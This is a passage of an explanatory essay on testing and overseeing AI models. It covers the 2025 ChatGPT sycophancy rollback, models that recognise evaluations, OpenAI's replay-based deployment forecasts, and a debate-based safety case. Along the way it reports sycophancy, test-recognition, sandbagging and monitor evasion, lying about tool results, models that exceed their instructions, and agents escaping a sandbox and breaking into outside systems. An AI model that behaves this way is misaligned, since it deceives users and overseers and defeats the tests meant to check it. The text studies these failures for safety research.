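The old model was also too flattering, though less so. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because an even earlier version would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. An A/B test of HH against GG could at best have detected the increase in flattery from one to the other. If each of several updates adds a little flattery, every comparison can look acceptable while the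 total keeps growing.

The journalists found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The article describes harm through the spring and summer of 2025, so an update that lasted a few days cannot explain most of it. A collection of cases also does not establish how often the chatbot was the cause, but it does show that ChatGPT was not a low-stakes setting for some users. OpenAI made a less validating model, GPT-5, the default in August, more than three months after the rollback.

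### Letting testers block a release

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, invite volunteers to try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It later began to forecast a new model's faults by replaying real conversations.

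Simon Willison (2025), in a commentary also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. That is a fair criticism of this decision, but one correct warning does not show how reliable testers' warnings are. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and it did not say how often testers had objected to a harmless one. Giving testers a veto could still be worthwhile even if many of their warnings were false, because delaying a personality update does users little harm.

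The new sycophancy tests check for the known fault more directly. The engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues did something similar when they added live failures to their test sets. The new tests will not catch a different fault that users also like.

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This remedy may not work as intended either, because the three-week study suggests that long-term satisfaction can favour flattery too. At Meta, new users who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be active a week later, so how often people return is not an independent check on whether they are better off.

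OpenAI still had commercial reasons to care about that figure. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder than its predecessor. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

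## Language models that recognise tests, and forecasts from replayed conversations

As far as anyone knows, the flattering ChatGPT update behaved in its live test just as it did after release. OpenAI could have measured the flattery but did not. A model that behaves well only during tests is a harder problem, because even a test that measures the right behaviour won't show how the model behaves after release.

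Hoeffding's inequality assumes that test data come from the same source as future data and that the model handles an input the same way whoever sent it. The admission models in Perth met the second condition automatically, because nothing in a patient's details showed whether a hospital or a researcher was running the model. A language model reads a whole conversation, which often shows its purpose. For example, few people outside a test ask for the answer to a competition problem in a fixed format.

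Test recognition, which researchers call evaluation awareness, is a model's ability to tell that it is taking a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. If it misbehaves only in this way, then

rate in the test / rate in use = (1 − share of tests recognised) / (1 − share of real conversations mistaken for tests).

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the ratio of its misbehaviour rate in tests to its rate in real use is 0.01/0.95, or 1 to 95. Testers would see misbehaviour in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and users would see it in 95 of every 10,000.

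### How researchers measure recognition

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used three methods to measure whether GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, recognised tests. They gave finished conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each was real or a test. They also had a model search GPT-5.2's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) for statements that it was taking an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends). Finally, they looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor the answer.

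| Measure | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning considers grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.8% to 76% |

The conventional tests included mathematics problems, programming tasks and scenarios that tempt a model to cheat or scheme. The copy mostly recognised tests by obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

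A recognition rate near 100% measures only whether the model can identify a test when asked. Recognising a mathematics competition problem does no harm if the model solves it as well as it can either way. In the alignment tests, GPT-5.2 raised the subject of being tested without prompting. Recognition matters there because a test can't reveal a model's usual behaviour if the model behaves better than usual during it.

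### Recognising a test and acting on it

Ideally, researchers would show that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by giving it the same task with and without the cues that reveal the test. Williams and colleagues used less direct evidence, having a model read GPT-5.2's reasoning and actions and rate how far thoughts about testing had influenced its decisions. The rating model found such influence more often in alignment tests than in replays of real conversations. These ratings are reliable only if GPT-5.2's written reasoning is a fair account of why it acted as it did.

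OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the safety report published with the model, distinguishes metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it is graded or monitored, from "oversight gaming", in which it acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. A model that expects a grader to check whether it asked for permission, and asks as it would have done anyway, is metagaming but not gaming oversight. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation had tried to learn how they would be scored.

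OpenAI judged Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but listed the model's ability to recognise tests as one of the limits on that conclusion. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. The news site Transformer called Astra "remarkably aware of being evaluated" and raised the concern that it might be pretending to behave well.

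Reading the model's reasoning is one way to investigate that concern, but it has become less dependable. OpenAI reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show how often it would do so unprompted.

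### Testing a new model on old conversations

If models recognise tests by their artificial prompts, developers can try using real prompts instead. In June 2026, OpenAI described a method for this called deployment simulation. To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, for example, the researchers started from users' conversations with GPT-5.2.

1. They sample user messages at random from recent conversations, after automatic removal of identifying details. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including GPT-5.2's reply.
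2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. The researchers fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. A grader, which is another language model, applies them, and the share of replies it flags becomes the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compare the rates.

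Fixing the graders in advance stops anyone from redefining misbehaviour once the outcomes are known, but the graders can still be wrong. A grader that misses half of all lies will do so in both the simulation and real use, so the two measured rates of lying can agree while both are too low.

Conventional safety tests can't supply such forecasts directly because their prompts don't represent ordinary use. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test, which the company uses in launch decisions, consists of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. A model that fails on 10% of these prompts will fail far less often in ordinary use, but the test alone doesn't show how much less.

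The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, across four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were content or conduct towards users that OpenAI prohibits, such as hateful content or encouraging emotional dependence, and nine were mainly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search.

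Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were a blind trial, since the researchers analysed the earlier launches in retrospect. They registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, then registered a second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The results below use the second set.

### What the forecasts got right

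Williams and colleagues first tested whether the simulation could predict which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Across three launches, the rate of a type of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

The baseline did worse partly because some of the misbehaviour was rare. Three of its six misses concerned extremist content. No model gave an unsafe reply to those prompts, so the test showed no change, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer. On the other ten occasions the simulation was right nine times and the baseline seven. The simulation predicted all three extremism changes correctly, but from very little evidence. It forecast a rate of 1.3 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, which would be only two or three cases if it used all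 of the roughly 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2.

The forecast rates were also usually close. The median error across all forecasts was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). An error that size would turn a true rate of 10 per 100,000 into a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The simulation best predicted how often models lie about tools, meaning they misstate what a search or other tool returned. That rate roughly tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the forecast was only 4% too low.

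GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1% and 5.4%). By the formula above, a model that misbehaved only in conversations it did not classify as tests would therefore misbehave at almost the same rate in both.

That comparison replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations, so the earlier replies were in its own style. In a real forecast, the new model reads replies that an older model wrote, which could reveal that the conversation is a replay. The GPT-5.4 results are reassuring, because the model wrote in its reasoning that it was taking a test about as often in replayed conversations (2.7 per 100,000) as in real ones (2.2 per 100,000). But a model can recognise a replay without writing that down, and a more capable model might notice differences that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 missed.

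### Where the forecasts failed

A forecaster without a simulation could assume that each rate would stay the same. Deployment simulation did not beat this assumption for GPT-5.4, although the researchers had registered the hypothesis that it would.

They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real outcome. If a forecast rate is *p* and graders flag *K* of *N* real replies, the score is

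−(*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)) / *N*,

and lower is better. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. To judge whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers calculated what the average would have been if each of the 20 differences had gone either way, which gives about a million combinations. About 66% of them favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the real results did (*p* = 0.66).

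A few common kinds of misbehaviour dominated this average.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting information it believes false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
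| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's success with lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its failure with false information. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

The researchers point out that the simulation did better on large changes, which matter most to a developer. It beat the assumption of no change on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. However, this way of dividing the results favours the simulation, because assuming no change is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group and by less than that in the second. A developer also doesn't know before release which group each kind of misbehaviour will fall into.

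The evidence that the simulation beats Challenging Prompts at forecasting rates is also weaker than it first appears. The second set of forecasts initially gave a *p*-value of 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found an error that had made the baseline look worse, and correcting it raised the *p*-value to 0.047. They say nobody should treat this result as confirmation of their hypothesis. The forecasts from before the release gave a *p*-value of 0.13.

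### The calculator-hacking miss

Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched, first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran their audit on a simulation of that launch and found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have learned of it before release. This is the best evidence that the audit can find something new, although it is a single example of a fairly common fault.

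The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0, so the forecast implied a drop of about 85%, but the rate roughly tripled.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Most of the error remained, so differences between the conversations that users held with the two models were not the main cause. The largest misses in general came mainly from the conditions of the replay. With perfectly realistic conditions, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

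Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software that serves ChatGPT. They have since addressed this. If they are right, the next forecasts should have fewer extreme errors, but they don't report repeating the GPT-5.4 forecast with the repaired system. Until such errors become rare, a developer who sees a low forecast can't tell whether the model is safe or the simulation is faulty.

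Tool use will remain hard to simulate even with matching software. A programming agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read files, change code or contact other services. The researchers can't let an untested model act on live systems, because it might do the damage they are trying to forecast. They used another language model to imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's programming agent. They gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

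A judge model then had to distinguish each simulated continuation from the real one. When the imitator lacked the extra information, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the imitator had all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The judge was based on GPT-5.4, and a later model might do better. OpenAI has already used the method for a newer release, GPT-6 Astra, and found that it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks.

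### What a replay cannot show

OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, and by the 3/*n* rule, a million conversations without a failure would still be consistent with a rate as high as 3 per million. If each of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in early 2025 had held one conversation a week, a one-in-ten-million failure would have occurred about 50 times a week. The researchers suggest sampling more heavily from conversations likely to cause trouble and then correcting for the uneven sample. This requires some idea of which conversations those are, so they also recommend continuing tests in which people deliberately try to make a model fail.

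The method also tests only one reply at a time. In real use, the user answers that reply, and the conversation may go somewhere it would not have gone with the old model. For example, someone who finds a new model more willing to discuss a delusion may keep returning to the subject. The replay misses this feedback because it contains only what users wrote to the old model. In the terms of performative prediction, the simulation tests the new model on data from *D*(old model) rather than from *D*(new model), which the new model's users will produce.

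For GPT-5.4, differences between the two models' conversations seem to have mattered less than the faults in the replay, since they changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But GPT-5.4 resembled GPT-5.2 and served the same users in the same product, and the researchers warn against assuming that the forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do. Even without a new model, rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's adjustments to the product may explain some of that.

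Replay forecasts are also limited by their graders. A replay could have measured the flattery in the April 2025 update only if OpenAI had written a grader for it or the audit had identified it as a fault. To detect dishonesty, graders need to read the model's private reasoning, which can show, for example, that the model believed its own statement was false. If newer models reveal less in their reasoning, as OpenAI reports of Astra, graders may flag fewer lies both before and after release. The forecast would then look accurate, and the model would look more honest than it is.

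Outside auditors have access to neither the models' private reasoning nor OpenAI's recent conversations. To test how well auditors could forecast misbehaviour, the researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. Forecasts from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Withholding the private reasoning from the graders raised the average error for dishonesty from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that chance could explain. An outside auditor could therefore make a rough check, at least on ordinary chat.

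### A launch that testing stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised task and one of reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

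Test recognition weakens a good result much more than a bad one, because a model that recognises a test may hide its faults to pass it. If it still deceives the testers, it will probably deceive users too, although an artificial scenario can provoke behaviour that would seldom occur in real use. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody can compare its test results with its behaviour among users. The decision shows that alignment tests can detect a problem serious enough to stop a launch, but not how many faulty models pass.

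That summer, after agents in the security evaluation broke into another company's systems, OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment training and thresholds. A stricter threshold catches more bad models, but it also gives developers a reason to keep adjusting a model until it passes. If they use the same tests each time, they risk adaptive overfitting, as with any other benchmark. OpenAI published the system card for a later version, GPT-6.2, on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. A pass by GPT-6.2 on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 had failed would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had written new versions of them after training.

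Cancelling a public release also does not protect the company's own staff and systems from a model they already use. For this reason, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that testing before public release does not adequately manage the risks of AI. OpenAI's rules for Astra partly meet this objection. Models of that class must now pass alignment evaluations before internal use, and go through a period of restricted use before staff can use them more widely as programming agents.

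## A proposed safety case for an AI system that is retrained throughout its use

A period of restricted use, like the one OpenAI now requires before its staff can use a new model widely, limits the damage a bad model can do while people find out how it behaves. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set out what a developer would need to show before relying on such a period for a system that outperforms people. Their paper, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, presents the argument as a safety case.

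A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a broad claim into smaller ones until each is supported by something a reviewer can check, such as a test result or a proof. It also lists "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence. The 2025 paper only sketches a safety case. Nobody could complete the argument yet, and the researchers wrote it partly to find out which evidence is missing.

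### A research agent in a sealed datacentre

The system in the sketch is a language-model agent that an AI company uses for its own research. The main worry is sabotage, such as faked experimental results that nobody notices. A typical task would take a person 5 to 15 days, and staff can't easily check the agent's work because the agent is slightly better at these tasks than they are.

The company runs two copies of the AI system. One answers researchers' questions but can't run code, and the company logs and monitors its conversations. The other works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it questions, let it run for a fixed period such as 12 hours, and receive something like a research paper. They then reset the datacentre, which makes it harder for the agent to spread a plan over several runs.

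This design depends on the datacentre containing the agent. Buhl and colleagues list escape as a threat that a full case would have to rule out, but they work through the argument only for sabotage, so containment would need separate, strong evidence. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026 had escaped their intended environment, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

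### Training by debate

To train the agent, developers need to reward correct answers that they cannot check themselves. In debate training, one AI player defends an answer and another looks for flaws. A judge, usually a model that imitates human judgements, decides who won, and training rewards the winner. Developers hope that people can recognise a flaw when an opponent points it out, even if they would not have found it alone.

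A complex answer may rest on thousands of steps, so the players argue about one step, then one part of that step, until they reach a question small enough to judge. Buhl and colleagues compare this to Go, where a single game between strong players follows only one path through the possible moves but is still evidence of which moves were best.

A dishonest player can get round this by offering an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither player can find in a reasonable time. The sketch uses a newer form of debate in which one player breaks the answer into subclaims and the other assigns each a probability. The researchers are optimistic that this makes obfuscated arguments a losing strategy. Experimental support for debate in general is limited. Debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but so far not when the information gap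 was smaller or absent.

The case then makes four claims.

1. Training has made the agent good at the game, so that neither player could do noticeably better by playing differently.
2. Players this good give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
3. Continued training during use keeps the share of wrong answers below a slightly higher level, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

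The biggest gap in the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain winning moves so that training never reinforces them. For example, it might keep a good counterargument hidden from people by never using it. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably.

The second claim needs a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as an impossibly long process in which judges consider every argument and counterargument. The proof would be about the rules of debate, not a particular trained network. The claim also needs evidence that the judges make no systematic mistakes, because training would teach the agent to exploit such mistakes.

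To support the third claim, the company has every answer and action debated during use, and retrains the model at short intervals with the same reward as before. If new questions cause more errors, the debates lower the model's reward for them, and retraining brings the error rate down. The model also gains less from recognising tests, since it would receive the same penalties in use if it behaved well only in training. The company would still have to show that it updates the model often enough and that the updates reach every copy.

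### Counting bad actions

The fourth claim is about how much harm the remaining errors could do. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every error serves a deliberate plan. They argue that sabotage would still take some minimum number of bad actions, *Z*, and that the agent is unlikely to make that many errors in one run.

Suppose that a run contains 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. The agent makes 10 errors per run on average. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run is about one in four million. But a model that is trying to cause harm could make 30 errors in every third run and none in the others, and its average would still be 10. So the error rate alone guarantees only that the chance of 30 or more errors in a run is at most one in three. Retraining during the run could stop the model before it reaches 30 errors,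 but only if the debates catch the errors.

Developers check the final paper more strictly. They train a separate version of the model to assess it, hold several debates about it, and use the paper only if it passes every debate. If each of five debates independently missed 10% of false papers, all five would miss the same false paper one time in 100,000. But the debates share a judge, so a paper that exploited a bias in that judge could pass all five.

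### What a regret bound promises

The third claim builds on an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. In such a situation, a model may do badly when its inputs change, but retraining will adapt it, and the total harm from its mistakes in the meantime will be small.

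The theory of online learning covers systems that are retrained throughout their use. It studies models that make decisions in rounds and learn as they go. A model's regret is the total amount by which it falls short of a better model over all the rounds. Christiano compares the deployed model with an aligned one, using three quantities.

- ρ is the most that any single decision can matter.
- *k* is the delay, counted in decisions, before the model can learn from a decision.
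- *T* is the total number of decisions.

The goal is a regret of at most order ρ*k*√*T*. Dividing by *T* gives an average shortfall of about ρ*k*/√*T* per decision, which shrinks as the system stays in use.

Suppose each wrong answer costs one dollar and the model learns from each answer before it gives the next, so ρ and *k* are both 1. If we ignore the constant in the bound, regret over a million answers is at most $1,000, or one error per 1,000 answers. Over 100 million answers, it is at most $10,000, or one error per 10,000 answers.

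A company could tolerate 1,000 one-dollar errors in a million answers. But the bound doesn't guarantee that any particular answer will be right. If one of the 1,000 errors causes $10 billion of damage, the error rate is still 0.1%, but the average loss is about $10,000 per answer. Because ρ measures the worst single decision, it rises to $10 billion, and the bound becomes a useless $10 trillion. Retraining after the error could make another disaster less likely but couldn't undo the damage.

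Delay makes the bound weaker even when every error is cheap.

| Delay before the model learns from an answer | Bound on losses over a million answers, at $1 per error | Answers needed before the bound falls to one error in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 answer | $1,000 | 1 million |
| 10 answers | $10,000 | 100 million |
| 100 answers | $100,000 | 10 billion |

Delays in practice can be much longer. OpenAI took about three days to make its first correction to the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, and by then the update had reached every user.

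For each decision, Christiano considers how much worse things would be if the AI made that choice and behaved ideally from then on. These losses add up to the total shortfall, so training that keeps the average loss small also keeps the total small. But if a decision could disable the training process or take control away from people, the loss from it would include everything lost afterwards. Christiano therefore requires that AI systems be unable to do either quickly.

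Two parts of the argument are unproven for real systems. The bound holds for ordinary training methods when the loss is convex, which again excludes neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for them anyway, on informal grounds. The argument also starts from a perfect measure of how good each decision is. Debate is an attempt to supply one, but it leaves some errors uncorrected, so Buhl and colleagues suggest a bound of order

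ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*.

The second term grows in proportion to use. If ε′ is 0.001, it adds up to 1,000 errors per million answers, however long retraining continues.

### When a few errors can do great harm

Buhl and colleagues state that their case works only in low-stakes settings. In a high-stakes setting, where a few errors can do great harm, the fourth claim fails by definition. The third fails too, because the developer can't wait for an error and then train it away. Before the model is used, the developer would need evidence that it was not just pretending to behave well and that it would cope with new situations.

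The researchers suggest two ways to extend the case. A developer could debate possible actions before the agent takes any of them, so that some errors would do no harm. Methods for finding the situations in which a model would behave badly might also help developers build training data that closely resemble real use. These methods may be needed to support the first claim anyway. The researchers are "far from confident" that these ideas will work.

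They also think the low-stakes condition will probably not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems, but that the sketch could still be useful for earlier systems, which might do safety research under tight restrictions before anyone builds more powerful ones. That plan rests on the long-disputed assumption that people can learn enough from weaker systems to make stronger ones safe.

### Can trial and error make powerful AI safe?

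In the 2021 essay, Christiano splits the problem into low-stakes decisions and catastrophes. He begins with low-stakes decisions because that part is easier to define, but he does not claim that advanced AI is low-stakes. He also warns that even if every decision were low-stakes, thousands of small changes that people do not understand could make things go badly wrong.

Wentworth (2022) argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that safety research should concentrate on the cases that trial and error cannot handle. Companies already fix the faults they notice. If that is enough to make AI safe, people will probably survive without much extra effort, so most of the danger lies in faults that nobody sees in time.

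Some faults stay hidden because people reward a system when they see no faults. If a software company pays its programmers to reduce the number of error messages, they may stop the program from reporting errors. Training on human approval has a similar effect. Wentworth cites a network that learned to hold a hand in front of a ball so that it looked to observers as if the hand had grasped the ball. Other faults take too long to appear for testing to catch them. Engine tests showed that leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its harm to people became clear only after decades of wide use.

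Wentworth also objects that a judge may know too little to tell which side is right, even after a debate. In Wentworth's example, a medieval lord who has never heard of gunpowder watches someone mix the ingredients. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says that the ritual lets people see distant places. In the sketch, the judge has to settle only a small question at the end of each debate, which might help the lord. But Buhl and colleagues concede that some expert knowledge, such as a feel for which research will succeed, may not break down into steps a judge can follow. A dishonest player might also defend a false claim by using a word in different senses at different steps.

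In the comments on Wentworth's essay, one reader objected that trial and error can help to some degree even when it doesn't fully work, and that finding certain failures early could lead to better methods. Wentworth replied that ordinary business would provide most of that help anyway, and put the chance that trial and error fails to align human-level AI close to 1. The reader answered that the examples could not justify that confidence, and that Christiano, whom Wentworth quotes at length, considers the problem much less severe. The flattering ChatGPT update gives each side some support, since public use exposed the fault within days but the rollback left a milder form of it.

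Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a stronger claim in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that researchers can run safe tests only "Before", while AI is too weak to kill everyone, but the AI has to behave well "After", when it could. They compare this to making a colleague called Bob the mock dictator of a town to see whether he could be trusted with a country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still remove him, so his good behaviour reveals little about what he would do with an army.

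Researchers could trick an AI into thinking that it had a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to fall for the trick is not the AI that matters, and that any lesson from it depends on an untested theory of how AIs change as they become more capable. In online learning terms, the distribution shifts at the first decision with unlimited loss, and there is no later round in which to correct it.

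Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) uses the Mars Observer spacecraft as an example of a mistake engineers could not reverse. The mission cost $813 million, and controllers lost contact with the craft after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked into its feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could apply the lesson to later spacecraft. Yudkowsky expects that nobody would survive a failed attempt at superintelligence to try again.

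Critics say that this undervalues what people can learn beforehand. Readers' comments on *Irretrievability* collect several earlier replies. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments and nonfatal failures. Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may attempt deception before they are good at it, giving researchers some chances to improve their methods. Joe Carlsmith adds that developers might catch systems trying to take over and learn from those attempts. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he has never denied that people can learn from experiments, but doubts that they will learn enough.

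The disagreement is therefore largely about how many of the lessons from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones, which nobody has measured. OpenAI's replay forecasts offer a little evidence, but only for models that closely resembled each other, and even then they badly underestimated one fault.

According to Lawfare, the book's central thesis is unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. That is a fair criticism of a confident prediction of disaster. But a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, and a developer who cannot answer those questions has not shown that the system is safe either.

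### Gradual release and limits on capability

OpenAI long argued that releasing AI gradually was itself a safety measure. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that the company decided it was best to give many people access to the technology so that they could get used to it and quickly expose its flaws. When two senior figures left that May, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching human-level AI and that empirical understanding could help guide the way, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*.

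Small, frequent releases fit Christiano's argument. Each model differs little from the last, and wide use reveals common faults sooner, so developers can correct them earlier. But small steps do not limit the harm a single decision can do once a model is powerful enough. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* similarly argues that a smooth transition from Before to After does not remove the need for lessons to carry across. Slower progress would give developers more attempts, though one of Wentworth's readers noted that they could still run out of time and that the problem would keep changing as the systems improved.

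By September 2026, OpenAI's leaders were less confident that they could keep learning at that pace. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, as Axios reported.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on shared limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would loosen these limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

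They want shared rules so that cautious labs do not fall behind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But the post does not say where that threshold lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), commenting on *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

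OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the figures but points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they were almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training, which perplexity does not measure. Scores also depend on each lab's data and how it divides text into units, so they are hard to compare across companies.

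Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures, offered to work on shared measures and agreed that labs must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. He considers the measure an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which it does not count.

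Labs, like the loan applicants in Kenya, would then have a reason to change whatever the rule measures. The shift that Kaplan predicts could also make models harder to oversee, because reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model can learn to win approval by flattery or by hiding its faults.

A safety case is one way for a lab to argue that its safeguards are sufficient, which even a perfect measure of capability would not settle. Buhl and colleagues note that several AI companies, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, have committed to producing safety cases or similar documents for future systems that cross capability thresholds. They write that the argument in their own safety case "is not strong with current techniques", and that developers will need much better methods before they can rely on arguments of this kind.

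## An aircraft collision-avoidance network with properties proved before use

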